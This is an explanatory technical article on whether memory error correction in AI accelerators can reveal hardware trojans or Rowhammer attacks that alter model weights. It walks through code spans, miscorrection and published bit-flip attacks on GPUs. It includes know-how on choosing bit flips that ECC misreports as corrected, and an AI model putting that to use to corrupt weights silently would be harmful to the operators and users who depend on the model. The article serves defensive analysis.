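# Can memory error correction expose a hardware trojan that alters model weights?

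## Model weights in memory, hardware trojans and error-correcting codes

Memory error correction stores a few extra bits alongside data so that hardware can detect when a bit has changed and, often, restore it. Engineers developed it to handle accidental errors from causes such as worn cells, electrical noise and stray particles. The processors that run large AI models rely on it. Such a model consists of billions of numbers, called weights, which are set during training and stay in memory while the model is in service, so changing the weights changes the model.

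A hardware trojan is a malicious change to a chip's circuitry, made during design, manufacture or packaging. Some trojans alter model weights by changing their bits. Error correction is designed to catch changed bits, so it can sometimes expose such a trojan. Whether it does depends on which bits change and where along the weight's route the change happens, so the route and the codes need to be described first.

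### The route of a weight

AI accelerators, the processors built for neural-network arithmetic, commonly store model weights in high-bandwidth memory (HBM). An HBM stack consists of a base die with dies of DRAM, the ordinary working memory of computers, stacked on top. The stack sits beside the accelerator chip in the same package.

DRAM stores each bit of a weight as the presence or absence of charge on a tiny capacitor called a cell. The cells lie in a grid of wires. *Understanding the Power Consumption of Modern High Bandwidth Memory* (2026) describes a layout in which the cells of each small block share a row of sense amplifiers, known as the row buffer. To read data, the memory controller, which turns the processor's requests into DRAM commands, first loads a whole row into the row buffer and then reads pieces of it.

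*RoMe* (Nam, Baek and colleagues, 2025) describes the data's path from that point down the stack. Each read takes 256 bits, or 32 bytes, from one bank, an array of cells that works independently of its neighbours. That is sixteen weights at two bytes each. The bits travel over the bank's own bus to a buffer that several banks share, then over a faster bus to the die's global wiring. Through-silicon vias, which are vertical wires that pass through the dies, then carry them down to the base die.

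The accelerator therefore always reads a weight together with other data, and it does so often. In Grok-1, one of the models that Nam and colleagues examined, every weight matrix but one exceeds 12 megabytes, so loading one of these matrices takes more than 375,000 reads of 32 bytes. A language model produces its output one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the accelerator fetches weights again for each token, always through the same few circuits.

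*DL-PIM* (2025) describes a base die that contains the area where the vias arrive, some test logic, and a physical interface (PHY), the circuitry that exchanges signals with the processor. The bits travel from the PHY through a silicon interposer, a slab of wiring beneath both chips, to a second PHY on the accelerator. Yogananda and Li report in *Beyond Host-Side Control* (2026) that the link for one HBM4 stack has 2,048 data wires, each running at 8 gigabits a second.

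The memory controller sits behind the second PHY. Its error-correction logic computes check bits when it writes data to memory and tests them when it reads the data back. After the test, the weight moves into memory on the accelerator itself, such as caches in a graphics processor (GPU) or buffers and scratchpads in more specialised designs. It then goes to the arithmetic units, many of which work in parallel, multiplying weights by the values computed so far from the input. The DRAM check bits are not sent with the weight after the test, so any protection in the on-chip memories comes from other codes.

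The order of these stations could change. Manufacturers now build the base die in processes fine enough for complex logic, and Yogananda and Li compare four ways of dividing the memory controller between it and the accelerator. Moving the complete controller into the stack would be commercially attractive because it would free 16.85 square millimetres of accelerator area per stack and 61 per cent of the chip edge that the memory interface occupies. The error-correction logic would move too, so the check would take place before the weight crosses to the accelerator, and the crossing would need a check of its own. In another of their layouts, command scheduling moves to the base die but error correction stays on the accelerator and still covers the crossing. The layout therefore affects what a trojan in the link or the base die could do, but a buyer could not tell which layout they have from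 the model's behaviour.

### Trigger, payload and the place of the change

Clements and Lao (2018), in *Hardware Trojan Attacks on Neural Networks*, divide a trojan into a trigger, the condition that activates it, and a payload, its effect on the circuit. The trigger is usually a rare condition, so that an infected chip passes ordinary functional tests. *Secure Machine Learning Hardware* (Lee, Ashok and colleagues, 2025), a survey of attacks and defences, describes the kinds of trigger that researchers have tried. Many respond to a particular input image or data value, or a sequence of them, that normal use is unlikely to produce. Others monitor the accelerator's control signals, for instance to detect when the processor reads an address many more times than it would in a normal workload. Only a few published trojans have no trigger and are always on, because tests after manufacture would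 probably reveal their effect.

Design houses, suppliers of ready-made circuit blocks, vendors of design software and foundries all contribute to a chip before it reaches its owner, and any of them could insert a trojan. An accelerator with HBM combines several kinds of die, so there is more than one place to look for one.

A hardware trojan's payload may leak data, drain a battery, or corrupt results without changing any weights. Clements and Lao built a trojan of the last kind, which altered the circuitry of a few neurons. Error correction in memory can't expose such a trojan, however good the code. But Lee and colleagues also list several trojans that make targeted changes to weight values, and *A Survey of Trojan Attacks and Defenses to Deep Neural Networks* (2024) mentions one that works through the memory controller and affects the model values written to memory.

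There are two ways to change a weight, and most of what follows depends on keeping them apart.

Stored tampering changes the copy of the weights in the memory cells. An inference accelerator, which runs a finished model, does not normally update the weights, so nothing overwrites the false value. Lee and colleagues point out that it can affect every later request until some mechanism detects it. The tampering also leaves a lasting mismatch between the altered word and the check bits stored with it, which the controller computed from the original word, unless the trojan has changed the check bits as well.

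Read-time tampering changes weights on their way to the processor and leaves the stored copy intact. The false value lasts only while the accelerator uses it. If the trigger is narrow enough, a technician who reads the weights from memory and compares them with a master copy will find nothing wrong, because the comparison doesn't activate the trojan.

A trojan that flips a bit in a DRAM row buffer is normally committing stored tampering, because reading a row drains its charge and the sense amplifiers then restore the cells from the values they hold. If the trojan flips the bit on the next bus instead, it is read-time tampering.

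Lee and colleagues describe attacks from outside the chip that flip bits in DRAM, using a laser, an electromagnetic pulse or repeated accesses to neighbouring rows, and others that modify traffic on the bus between memory and processor. They add that some GPU security models treat HBM as trustworthy because snoopers can't reach a bus inside the package. That is a fair argument about snoopers, but it doesn't apply to a trojan, which is already inside the package when it is delivered.

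### Check bits, codewords and syndromes

As Sankaranarayanan explains in *Error Correction Code (ECC) in DDR Memories* (2020), the controller computes check bits from the data at each write and stores both. At each read, it fetches both, recomputes the check bits from the fetched data, and compares the two sets. It passes the data on if they match and otherwise tries to identify which bit is wrong.

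Data together with the check bits that match it form a codeword. The difference between the expected and the received check bits is the syndrome, and a syndrome of zero means that data and check bits match. In the usual notation a code has a parity-check matrix *H*, a grid of zeros and ones in which each row marks the positions that one check covers. With arithmetic in which 1 + 1 = 0, a word *c* is a codeword if and only if *Hc* = 0. Suppose that the memory held *c* and that some pattern of flips *e* has been at work, so that the controller receives *y* = *c* + *e*. The syndrome is then

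*s* = *Hy* = *Hc* + *He* = *He*.

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) note in *Cerberus*, a proposal for coordinating the several codes in modern memory, that the syndrome depends only on the error pattern, so a decoder can estimate the error without knowing the data. It also follows that the same flips give the same syndrome whatever caused them, so a single reading cannot distinguish tampering from a worn cell.

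How many errors a code can detect or correct depends on how far apart its codewords are. The distance between two words is the number of positions in which they differ, and a code's minimum distance is the smallest distance between any two codewords. *Error Detecting and Error Correcting Codes* (Hamming, 1950) introduced this geometry and worked out what a decoder can do at each minimum distance. With a minimum distance of 2, any single flip produces a word that is not a codeword, so the decoder can detect it. With 3, a single flip leaves the word nearer to the original than to any other codeword, so the decoder can repair it. With 4, the decoder can repair any single flip and detect any two. Codes of this last type are called SEC-DED, for single-error correction, double-error detection, and were long the standard protection for server memory.

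### Eight bits by hand

Hamming's SEC-DED example protects four data bits with four check bits. The positions are numbered 1 to 8 from the left, and the data bits go in positions 3, 5, 6 and 7. The bit in position 1 makes the number of ones in positions 1, 3, 5 and 7 even (check A). Position 2 does the same for positions 2, 3, 6 and 7 (check B), and position 4 for positions 4, 5, 6 and 7 (check C). Position 8 makes the number of ones in the whole word even.

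For example, the data 1100 puts ones in positions 3 and 5 and zeros in positions 6 and 7. Check A already covers two ones, so position 1 is 0. Checks B and C each cover a single one, so positions 2 and 4 are 1. The first seven positions now contain four ones, an even number, so position 8 is 0. The codeword is 01111000.

To decode, the hardware repeats the checks and adds 1 if A fails, 2 if B fails and 4 if C fails. If a single bit has flipped in the first seven positions, the sum is that bit's position number. The count over the whole word then distinguishes odd numbers of flips from even ones. The table shows what happens to the word as more of its bits flip.

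| Positions flipped | Word received | Failed checks | Number | Ones in the word | Decoder's action | Data delivered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 01111000 | none | 0 | even | none | 1100 |
| 5 | 01110000 | A, C | 5 | odd | flips position 5 | 1100 |
| 5, 6 | 01110100 | A, B | 3 | even | reports an uncorrectable error | none |
| 5, 6, 7 | 01110110 | C | 4 | odd | flips position 4 | 1011 |

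One flip causes no harm because the decoder can correct it. Checks A and C fail, their values add up to 5 (1 + 4), and the decoder restores position 5. With two flips, the sum is 3, although position 3 is correct. The decoder doesn't change position 3 because the overall count is even, and a single flip would have made it odd. Instead, it reports an error that it cannot fix.

After three flips, the count is odd, as it would be after one flip, and the number points to position 4, which holds a correct check bit. The decoder flips that bit, producing 01100110, the valid codeword for the data 1011, so every check now succeeds. All three false data bits remain, and the decoder has changed the only bit that was still inconsistent with them. If the system keeps a log, it records one corrected error.

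In this small code, three flips always cause a false repair, because every word with an odd number of flips is one flip away from some codeword. Larger codes can detect some triple flips. According to Sankaranarayanan, servers commonly use 64 data bits with 8 check bits. In a Hamming code of that size, the number used to locate an error can take 128 values, of which only 72 correspond to an actual bit. Three flips that produce one of the other 56 values are reported as an uncorrectable error, and the rest cause a false repair.

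Some of this results from correcting errors at all. Hamming observed that a designer can trade correction for detection at a given minimum distance. A decoder for the eight-bit code that reported every nonzero syndrome as a fault, without attempting a repair, would catch every case of one, two or three flips. It would also halt work whenever a stray particle flipped a bit, which is why nobody runs large memories this way.

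### Four outcomes

A decoder that receives a corrupted word can therefore end in one of four ways, which Kim and colleagues also distinguish:

- It repairs the word, and the original data comes out.
- It detects an error that it cannot correct.
- It miscorrects, producing a valid codeword other than the original.
- It notices nothing, because the flips have turned one codeword into another and the syndrome is zero.

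Miscorrected and undetected errors are both silent data corruption, meaning that wrong data is delivered as if it were correct. The eight-bit example did not include an undetected error, which requires at least four bit flips in a code with minimum distance 4.

A repair defeats an attempt to alter weights, since the processor still computes with the true weight. A detected uncorrectable error also spoils the attempt, because the data is lost, the system logs the event, and an operator may investigate. After a miscorrection, the processor uses false weights, possibly with one more wrong bit than the trojan introduced, but the system records a successful repair. An operator who sees only a count of corrected errors cannot tell a miscorrection from a true correction. A change that error correction does not detect leaves no trace in the memory's own records.

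Error-correcting codes therefore offer some protection. If a trojan alters one bit per codeword before the check, the code corrects the changes and the system logs them. If a trojan carelessly replaced 72-bit words with random ones, then under the same code each word would have a 71 per cent chance of raising an uncorrectable error, a 28 per cent chance of being miscorrected, and only a 1 in 256 chance of passing unchanged. An alarm would be almost certain after a few dozen words.

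### Accidents and choices

An error-correcting code's guarantees depend on how many bits have flipped, whatever the cause. They are useful in practice because small numbers of flips are assumed to be far more common than large ones, but that is an assumption about accidental errors.

Hamming developed his codes to deal with failures in a pair of relay computers. Two or three of their 8,900 relays failed each day, or about one failure in every two to three million operations. The machines could detect these failures but often then abandoned the computation, so work was lost on unattended nights and weekends. His codes suited the "isolated errors" he described. He also listed jamming among the likely uses, but a jammer adds noise to a signal and does not pick out individual digits. Seventy years later, Sankaranarayanan lists causes of DRAM errors that are broadly similar to relay failures: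 defects, electrical noise and alpha particles.

Suppose each bit of a 72-bit word has an independent one-in-a-billion chance of flipping between one read and the next, a made-up but plausible figure. The chance that one bit of the word flips is then about 7 in 100 million, and the chance that three flip is about 6 in 10²³, which an engineer can reasonably disregard. Real bit flips are not always independent. Kim and colleagues report that in recent DRAM a failing component can corrupt 8 to 32 neighbouring bits in one access, and manufacturers have responded with stronger codes inside the DRAM die, on the link and in the controller. These codes are better suited to the faults that memory now suffers, but they are still designed around the patterns that physical failures produce.

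A trojan need not follow any such pattern, because its designer chooses which bits change. If the designer wants three flips in one word, all three occur every time the trigger fires. The tiny probability in the last paragraph does not apply, because it was for flips that coincide by chance. The designer can also choose flips that lead to another codeword over flips that the code would report as an error.

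The choice of bits also matters for the model. In bfloat16, a common two-byte number format, flipping the lowest bit of a weight of 0.5 gives about 0.504, a change too small to notice in most networks. Flipping the highest bit of its exponent gives roughly 1.7 × 10³⁸. Lee and colleagues note that neural networks generally tolerate small random noise in their weights, so attackers search for the bits that do the most damage. In one experiment they cite, 10 to 20 well-chosen flips reduced a network to guessing. Such an attack has to get past the error-correcting code in very few of the words in a memory of many gigabytes.

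However, searches of this kind require full knowledge of the network, and a person who alters a memory die may do so before anyone has trained the model that will run on it. Clements and Lao considered an easier case for the attacker, in which the circuit was built around one finished network whose weights the attacker could read. A trojan in general-purpose memory would have to receive its targets later or make cruder changes. Learning the error-correcting code is a smaller obstacle, because the code is part of the hardware. Kim and colleagues note that vendors often keep the details of their strongest controller codes confidential, but this secrecy is less effective against someone within the design chain than against outsiders.

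Three questions remain open. Do the codes in actual memory systems expose tampering with weights when it happens on a part of the route they cover? Can a trojan avoid them, either by acting after the check or by supplying check bits that match its changes? And do corrected-error logs and scrubbing (the background reading of memory to find and repair errors before they accumulate) give an operator a usable sign of tampering, when ordinary wear also fills those logs?

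## What on-die, link and controller codes each cover

An error-correcting code can detect a change only if it happens after the encoder computes the check bits and before the decoder compares them with the data. This part of the data's path is the code's protected span. If a weight changes before the span, the encoder computes check bits that match the altered value, and the decoder finds no error. A change after the span goes undetected because the code makes no further comparison. The number of flipped bits affects detection only for changes inside the span.

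For most of the history of computer memory there was one such span, and it belonged to the memory controller. Kim and colleagues describe how manufacturers have since added two more codes, so that current memories can have three layers:

- System ECC is the controller's own code. Its span runs from the controller across the connection, through the cells and back again.
- On-die ECC works inside the DRAM die. Banks come in groups, and each group has an encoder for data on its way to the cells and a decoder for data on its way out. The span covers the cells, the row buffers and the wiring as far as the decoder.
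- Link ECC covers a single crossing between controller and memory. The sender computes the check bits, and the receiver tests them on arrival and has no further use for them.

### Code sizes in four kinds of memory

In HBM3, the controller and the die encode the same data one after the other. Murdock (2022) explains in *What Designers Need to Know About HBM3* that the controller can attach 16 check bits to every 256 data bits, making a 272-bit word. The die treats all 272 bits as data and adds 32 check bits, so the cells hold 304 bits. The on-die code thus protects the controller's check bits as well as the weights.

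HBM4 keeps these sizes. Its on-die code works on symbols, aligned groups of 16 bits that the decoder handles as a unit. The decoder can correct any number of wrong bits in a word if they all lie in one symbol, but it cannot correct two wrong bits in different symbols. *RangeGuard* (Ko, Yeon and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for protecting neural networks against memory errors, reports the same correction capability for HBM3.

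DDR5, the memory on the plug-in modules of current servers, has a weaker on-die code. *Improving Memory Reliability by Bounding DRAM Faults* (Criss, Bains and colleagues, 2020) describes it as having 8 check bits for 128 data bits, enough to correct one wrong bit. Server modules compensate with extra chips that store the controller's check bits. LPDDR6, a low-power memory for mobile devices, divides its check bits evenly among the layers. The table compares the sizes.

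| Memory | On-die code | Link code | Room for the controller's code |
|---|---|---|---|
| HBM3 | 32 check bits over 272 bits; corrects one 16-bit symbol | parity on the data bus | 16 check bits per 256 data bits |
| HBM4 | 32 check bits over 272 bits; corrects one 16-bit symbol | one parity bit per 32 data pins | 16 check bits per 256 data bits |
| DDR5 | 8 check bits per 128 data bits; corrects one bit | 8-bit CRC per four data pins | 64 or 128 check bits per 512 data bits, depending on the module |
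| LPDDR6 | 16 check bits over 272 bits; SEC-DED | 16 check bits over 272 bits; detects errors or corrects one bit | 16 check bits per 256 data bits |

The link codes differ considerably in strength. A parity bit is a single odd-or-even check, like position 8 in Hamming's example, so it misses any even number of flips. HBM4 transfers 32 bytes over 32 pins in eight steps, with one parity bit for each step. Kim and colleagues simulated a timing-signal fault that garbles many pins at once, and this parity caught it only about half the time. DDR5 uses a cyclic redundancy check (CRC), a type of code designed to detect errors. A 16-bit CRC, for instance, catches every burst of errors confined to 16 consecutive bits.

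### One write and one read

When a server loads a model into HBM3, the system span begins at the controller, which computes 16 check bits for each 32 bytes of weights. The accelerator's physical interface then adds parity to protect the data on its way to the memory. The memory's interface checks the parity and discards it. A receiver that finds an error can request the data again. *Making Strong Error-Correcting Codes Work Effectively for HBM in AI Inference* (Xie, Ma and colleagues, 2025) places both ends of the parity check in these interfaces.

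The 272 bits then travel up the through-silicon vias to their bank group. Only the controller's check bits protect the weights on this stretch, because the parity is gone and the die has not yet encoded the data. The bank group's encoder then computes 32 more check bits, and the cells store the whole 304-bit word.

Nothing tests the controller's 16 check bits during a write. If a weight changes on the vias, the bank group's encoder computes on-die check bits that match the altered value, so the on-die code never detects the change. The altered weight still doesn't match the controller's check bits, and this mismatch is detected when the accelerator first reads the weight, perhaps long after the change.

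A read runs in the opposite direction. The bank group's decoder computes a syndrome for the 304 bits, corrects a faulty symbol if it can, and discards the 32 on-die check bits. The remaining 272 bits travel down the vias to the memory's interface, which adds new parity. The accelerator's interface checks that parity and discards it. The controller then tests its own 16 check bits and discards them.

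The four segments of the return journey therefore have different protection:

| Where a weight changes during a read | Codes that cover the change |
|---|---|
| Cells, row buffer or wiring before the bank group's decoder | on-die, then system |
| Vias and other wiring between that decoder and the memory's interface | system |
| Connection between the two interfaces | link and system |
| Beyond the controller's check | none of the three |

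In all but the last of these places, system ECC is the code that checks the word after it has been changed. In HBM, system ECC has the fewest check bits of any stored code.

Criss and colleagues note that the DDR5 standard forbids a die from writing corrections back to its cells during ordinary reads. A bit in a weak cell can therefore stay wrong in storage while the die delivers it correctly every time, until a new write or a background check replaces it. The same would happen to a single bit that a trojan had altered in the cells, so the alteration would have no effect and the controller would get no sign of it.

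### Why dies repair errors in silence

Manufacturers adopted on-die ECC mainly to improve yield. As they shrink DRAM cells, more cells hold their charge poorly, and a die with billions of them will always contain some bad ones. The traditional remedy is to replace faulty rows and columns with spares built into the die. Alam and Gupta note in *COMET* (2022), a study of how on-die and controller codes interact, that spares have become expensive as faults multiply. A code that repairs one bad bit in every 128 lets a manufacturer sell dies that would otherwise fail inspection. Correcting one bit is usually enough because single-bit errors generally predominate once a manufacturing process matures, according to *Enabling Effective Error Mitigation in Memory Chips That Use On-Die Error-Correcting Codes* (2022).

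DRAM makers also deliberately mask faults inside a device, Kim and colleagues write, because raw error counts could harm a product's reputation and raise warranty questions. As a result, manufacturers do not disclose their on-die codes, and the check bits and syndromes never leave the chip, according to *Bit-Exact ECC Recovery (BEER)* (2020). The errors that do leave the chip depend on both the code and the fault, so two dies with the same weak cells can produce different errors at their pins. However, BEER is a method for working out a die's code from the way its cells lose charge.

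A DDR5 die sends the controller 128 corrected data bits and, as Criss and colleagues state, no signal that it has detected or corrected an error. The controller therefore cannot record any change that the die repairs, accidental or deliberate, which is a drawback for an operator looking for tampering.

HBM3 is more forthcoming. Two severity signals accompany each read, and Murdock lists the four messages that they can carry:

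- the data had no errors;
- the die corrected a single error;
- the die corrected multiple errors;
- errors remain uncorrected.

If a trojan altered one bit in the cells of an HBM3 stack, a die that reports errors correctly would signal a corrected error every time the accelerator read that address. The signals don't identify which bits the die changed, so the controller can't tell whether a correction restored a weight or damaged it.

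When errors are random, HBM4's on-die decoder should rarely "repair" the wrong symbol. Kim and colleagues put the chance that the code detects an uncorrectable error at about 99.97 per cent, which follows from the size of the code. With 32 check bits there are 2³², or about 4.3 billion, possible syndromes. A 304-bit word has 19 symbols, each of which can be wrong in 65,535 ways, so about 1.2 million syndromes look like an error in one symbol. A random syndrome is one of these about 0.03 per cent of the time, and the decoder then changes the wrong symbol. This rate may not apply to a trojan that chooses which bits to alter. The severity signals also come from the memory itself, so they are much weaker evidence about a die that may contain the trojan than about a sound one.

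### Two decoders in a row

On-die correction can make the controller's code less reliable. Alam and Gupta studied a common pairing, in which the die corrects one bit in each 136-bit word and the controller applies SEC-DED to 72-bit words.

When one bit flips, the syndrome equals that bit's column in the parity-check matrix *H*. When two flip, it equals the sum of their columns, which may match the column of a third bit. In Alam and Gupta's example, columns 1 and 2 add up to column 4. If bits 1 and 2 are wrong, the on-die decoder computes the syndrome of an error in bit 4 and flips that bit, leaving three wrong bits in the word.

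Such coincidences are common because 136 of the 255 nonzero syndromes that eight check bits allow are assigned to individual bits. Across ten randomly constructed codes, on-die correction turned an average of more than 45 per cent of double-bit errors into triple-bit errors. The controller then miscorrected about 55 per cent of the triple-bit errors that it received in one word, close to the 72 in 128 expected for a code of that size. Up to a quarter of double-bit errors therefore end as silent data corruption, whereas the controller would have detected all of them without the on-die code.

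That quarter is a worst case because it requires all three wrong bits to arrive in the same controller word. Server modules usually spread each controller word over several chips, and each chip's 128 bits over several controller words. Alam and Gupta found the risk more than 150 times higher when one chip supplies all 64 data bits than when sixteen chips supply four each. At the highest error rate they considered, one wrong stored bit in 10,000, silent corruption occurs about once in 300,000 controller words with a single chip and once in 3 million accesses with chips that send 16 bits at a time. By their analysis, the on-die code still cuts system failures by more than 35 per cent overall.

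When a die with single-error correction is paired with an SEC-DED controller, the controller will report some pairs of bit flips in the cells as a corrected error but return a wrong weight. For tampering, the existence of such pairs matters more than the averages.

Manufacturers can limit where the on-die code makes false repairs. Criss and colleagues, from Intel, Microsoft and SK Hynix, propose dividing the data from each chip into regions of at most 32 bits and choosing the columns of *H* so that errors within one region can cause a false repair only in that region or in the on-die check bits, which stay in the chip. A controller that can correct a whole region can then fix both the original errors and any false repair in the data. Kim and colleagues say that DDR5 enforces this rule, but Criss and colleagues describe it as optional for vendors. The scheme assumes that a fault begins in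 one region, whereas a trojan could alter bits in several. Faults that also corrupt the on-die check bits can still cause a false repair anywhere in the word, because every column of *H* is a sum of the check bits' columns.

HBM has a stronger on-die code, so the figures of 45 and 55 per cent do not apply to it. In simulations by Kim and colleagues, two single-bit errors in an HBM4 bank fell in the same symbol about 5 per cent of the time, and when they did, the on-die code corrected them. Nearly all the rest ended as detected uncorrectable errors. The rate of silent corruption was 0.03 per cent with SEC-DED in the controller and zero to three decimal places with a CRC there instead.

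### Sixteen bits to detect or to correct

The HBM standard reserves space for the controller's 16 check bits but lets the processor maker decide how to use them. The controller can use them for SEC-DED or for a CRC, which only detects errors. Kim and colleagues estimate that SEC-DED misses or miscorrects about 0.4 per cent of errors, compared with 0.002 per cent for a CRC.

The gap comes from how each code treats the 65,536 possible syndromes that sixteen check bits give. If a change scrambles a word thoroughly, each syndrome is about equally likely. A CRC misses the change only when the syndrome is zero, which happens once in 65,536 words, or 0.0015 per cent of the time. A SEC-DED decoder misses that case too, and it also miscorrects the word when the syndrome is one of the 272 that point to a single bit. It therefore fails on 273 of the 65,536 syndromes, or 0.42 per cent of the time. Hamming's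 trade between correction and detection makes failure about 273 times as likely here.

A CRC detects errors but can't correct them, so even small faults that on-die ECC doesn't cover become disruptive. When Kim and colleagues simulated a single bit flip in the circuitry between an HBM4 bank group and the controller, SEC-DED corrected it every time, while the CRC detected it every time. A second read may return the right data if the fault was momentary, but a broken via will keep failing. Such faults do occur, and Ko and colleagues list vias, microbumps and input-output circuits among the places that on-die ECC can't protect. They add that one failed driver inside a bank can corrupt 32 bits at once, twice what the on-die code can correct.

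An operator worried about tampering would choose the CRC over SEC-DED. Both codes handle a single bit flip on the vias, but a CRC also detects multi-bit errors that SEC-DED might wrongly report as corrected.

### Which code shipping processors use

Buyers can't easily find out which choice a GPU's designers made, because vendors don't publish their controllers' codes and the researchers who describe them disagree. Kim and colleagues say that most HBM systems use a CRC. In *Breaking the HBM Bit Cost Barrier*, Xie, Ul Haq and colleagues (2025) also describe a two-byte CRC that the host generates and verifies for each 32-byte word, but they say only that the HBM3 interface permits it. Ko and colleagues state that NVIDIA's H100, a GPU with HBM3, has a controller code that corrects single errors. The disagreement is odd because Jungrae Kim of Sungkyunkwan University co-wrote both *Cerberus* and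 *RangeGuard*, which date from the same month.

Both statements could be true if the H100 is an exception, or if its controller combines functions in a way that neither paper describes. Neither paper measures the H100's code. Until someone publishes a measurement, an estimate of what the H100 would miss could be too high or too low by a factor of nearly 300.

In *GPUThor*, Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026) examined NVIDIA workstation cards that use GDDR6, a graphics memory mounted on the circuit board. From earlier analyses, they infer that every 32 data bytes have two check bytes, each providing SEC-DED for 16 of them. One check byte is slightly too few for this, because its eight bits leave 128 syndromes for locating a single error in a SEC-DED code, while 16 data bytes and a check byte have 136 bit positions. Either the two check bytes work together over all 32 data bytes, or some double-bit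 errors are indistinguishable from single ones. They may still be right that the code corrects one error.

Makers of programmable chips disclose more. AMD's *Error Correction Code* (2023) documents an HBM controller that computes eight SEC-DED check bits with each burst of write data, stores them in the HBM and can check them on reads. The controller logs errors and can be set to write corrected values back, which reduces efficiency. Intel's *High Bandwidth Memory (HBM2) Interface FPGA IP User Guide* (2024) places a similar encoder and decoder in the controller's subsystem and warns that they cannot correct or detect errors of more than two bits. Both documents show that SEC-DED controllers for HBM exist, but neither covers the GPUs that run most large models.

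### Moving correction out of the die

Several research groups want to move correction from the die to the controller, mostly to save money. In *Making Strong Error-Correcting Codes Work Effectively for HBM in AI Inference*, Xie and colleagues express the cost of a gigabyte as

*C*(*θ*) = *C*<sub>wafer</sub> / (*N* · *p*(*θ*) · *c*),

where *θ* is the highest raw error rate that the buyer will accept, *N* the number of dies on a wafer, *p*(*θ*) the share of dies that meet the limit and *c* the capacity of each. Accepting more errors can't reduce the share of dies that pass, so it can't raise the cost. They do not estimate the saving, which depends on figures that vendors keep private.

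The design gives each 32-byte chunk four check bytes, which let the controller repair two wrong bytes. If the controller finds worse damage, it marks the chunk as lost, and a second code spanning about two kilobytes rebuilds it. Marking helps because a known loss takes up half as much of the code's repair capacity as an error the decoder has to locate. A code with *r* check symbols can repair *T* unlocated errors and *E* known losses as long as 2*T* + *E* ≤ *r*. In simulations, the design kept about 79 per cent of the speed of HBM with on-die ECC and worked with up to one in a thousand raw bits wrong.

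The proposal has a clear advantage for exposing tampering because all protection of the stored bits would be encoded and checked in the processor, and the controller would receive every altered bit as it was stored in the cells. But the controller would also receive many accidental errors. If one bit in a thousand is wrong, about a quarter of all chunks contain an error, so one more corrected chunk would hardly stand out.

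Both proposals by Xie and colleagues include a riskier option, in which the controller protects only the exponent bits of each weight and leaves the others without any code. *Breaking the HBM Bit Cost Barrier* supports this option with a test on three language models. Flipping one exponent bit in a thousand lowered normalised accuracy on a general-knowledge benchmark to as little as 38 per cent. Flipping fraction bits at the same rate left it at 94 per cent or more, and flipping sign bits left it at 84 per cent or more. The test flipped bits at random, but a trojan could reverse the signs of chosen weights, and the memory system would record no error because no check bits would cover the signs.

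*Unity ECC* makes the equivalent proposal for DDR5, where separate on-die and controller codes add 32.8 per cent to the stored data. It drops the on-die code and strengthens the controller's so that it can correct two wrong bits or the failure of a whole chip. Kim and colleagues object that such designs do not account for vendors' wish to conceal faults. Their proposal, Cerberus, keeps repair on the die but has the controller compute all the check bits, 32 for every 256 data bits. When data arrives, the die checks it against half of these bits and stores all of them. When the data is read, the die uses the same half to correct single-bit errors, and the controller then checks the data against the full set.

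In current HBM, the die computes its own check bits, so a weight that changes on its way up the vias gets check bits that match the changed value. This would not happen under Cerberus, because the die would no longer compute them. Cerberus also needs a third less storage for check bits than HBM4 and corrects more errors beyond the bank group. But strengthening the controller's error correction again weakens its detection. In the simulations of faults that scramble 32 bits, 0.026 per cent became silent corruption under Cerberus, compared with about a millionth of one per cent for HBM4 with a CRC in the controller.

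## What deliberate bit flips have shown about error correction

Most experimental evidence about how well error-correcting codes protect memory against deliberate attack comes from Rowhammer, a way of flipping DRAM bits from software. A program accesses one row of cells so rapidly that cells in neighbouring rows leak charge and some change value. The program can do this without permission to write to the neighbouring rows. Researchers documented the effect in 2014. Memory makers responded with circuits that refresh the rows next to heavily used ones, but attackers have repeatedly found ways around them.

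Rowhammer tampers with stored data by flipping bits in the memory cells, so every code that protects stored data covers the changed bits.

### From server modules to graphics cards

*ECCploit* (2018), from the VUSec group at Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam, showed that Rowhammer could reliably produce bit flips that got past the error correction of servers with DDR3 memory. This challenged a common belief that error correction made servers safe from Rowhammer.

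In *ECC.fail*, Kamadan, Wang and colleagues (2025) also flipped bits that error correction failed to stop, this time on DDR4 servers. They altered an RSA public key, the number that a server uses to check whether a message carries a genuine signature. The server then accepted messages that the original key would have rejected. Error correction could likewise fail to stop a change to a model weight in memory, and the processor would then compute with the altered value.

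Phoenix, an attack on DDR5 by Meyer, Jattke and colleagues, flipped bits despite the on-die error-correcting code. That code should repair any single wrong bit among 128, so a flip that reached the processor presumably began as at least two flips in the same 128-bit word. *RowHammer Attack* (The Hacker News, 2025) quotes the researchers' advice to triple the refresh rate, which stopped the flips on their test systems.

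*GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) applied the method to NVIDIA's RTX A6000, a workstation card with GDDR6 memory. The researchers wanted to know whether such cards were vulnerable, because GPU memory refreshes its cells faster than ordinary memory and may contain undisclosed defences. They obtained about two flips per bank and used them to alter the weights of image classifiers. The project's page shows that each network was less accurate with the flip than without it.

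Turning on error correction stopped this attack because the decoder repairs two flips unless they fall in the same protected unit, which is rare when flips land at random. Lin and colleagues believe that each SEC-DED code on the card protects 16 bytes of data. A bank holds about 8.4 million units of that size, so two randomly placed flips would share one about once in 8.4 million cases.

In July 2025 NVIDIA advised customers to enable system ECC as the main defence against Rowhammer. TechSpot's *Nvidia workstation GPUs fall to first-ever GDDR6 Rowhammer bit-flip attack* adds that newer cards with on-die ECC turn on that on-die protection automatically.

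### GPUThor with error correction off

A year later, in *GPUThor*, Lin and colleagues caused thousands of times as many flips. They tested four banks on each of four workstation cards, first with error correction off, and counted how often several flips fell in the same 16 bytes.

| Card | Flips per bank | Double flips, four banks | Doubles expected by chance | Triple flips, four banks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
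| A4000 | 4,548 | 13 | 10 | 0 |
| A4500 | 4,689 | 15 | 10 | 0 |
| A5000 | 23,597 | 306 | 266 | 2 |
| A6000 | 14,311 | 53 | 49 | 0 |

The chance column, which is not from the paper, assumes that *n* flips land independently among the *N* units of a bank. There are about *n*²/2 pairs of flips, and each pair shares a unit with probability 1/*N*, so a bank should contain about *n*²/(2*N*) doubles. *N* is 8.4 million on the A6000 and half that on the other cards.

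The team found 387 doubles, compared with about 335 expected by chance alone. Some excess is unsurprising because banks differ in quality. One bank of the A5000 had 137 doubles and another had 40. The attackers apparently caused so many flips that some fell in pairs by chance, rather than placing them in pairs. Because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of flips, a code that was ample against *GPUHammer* became inadequate.

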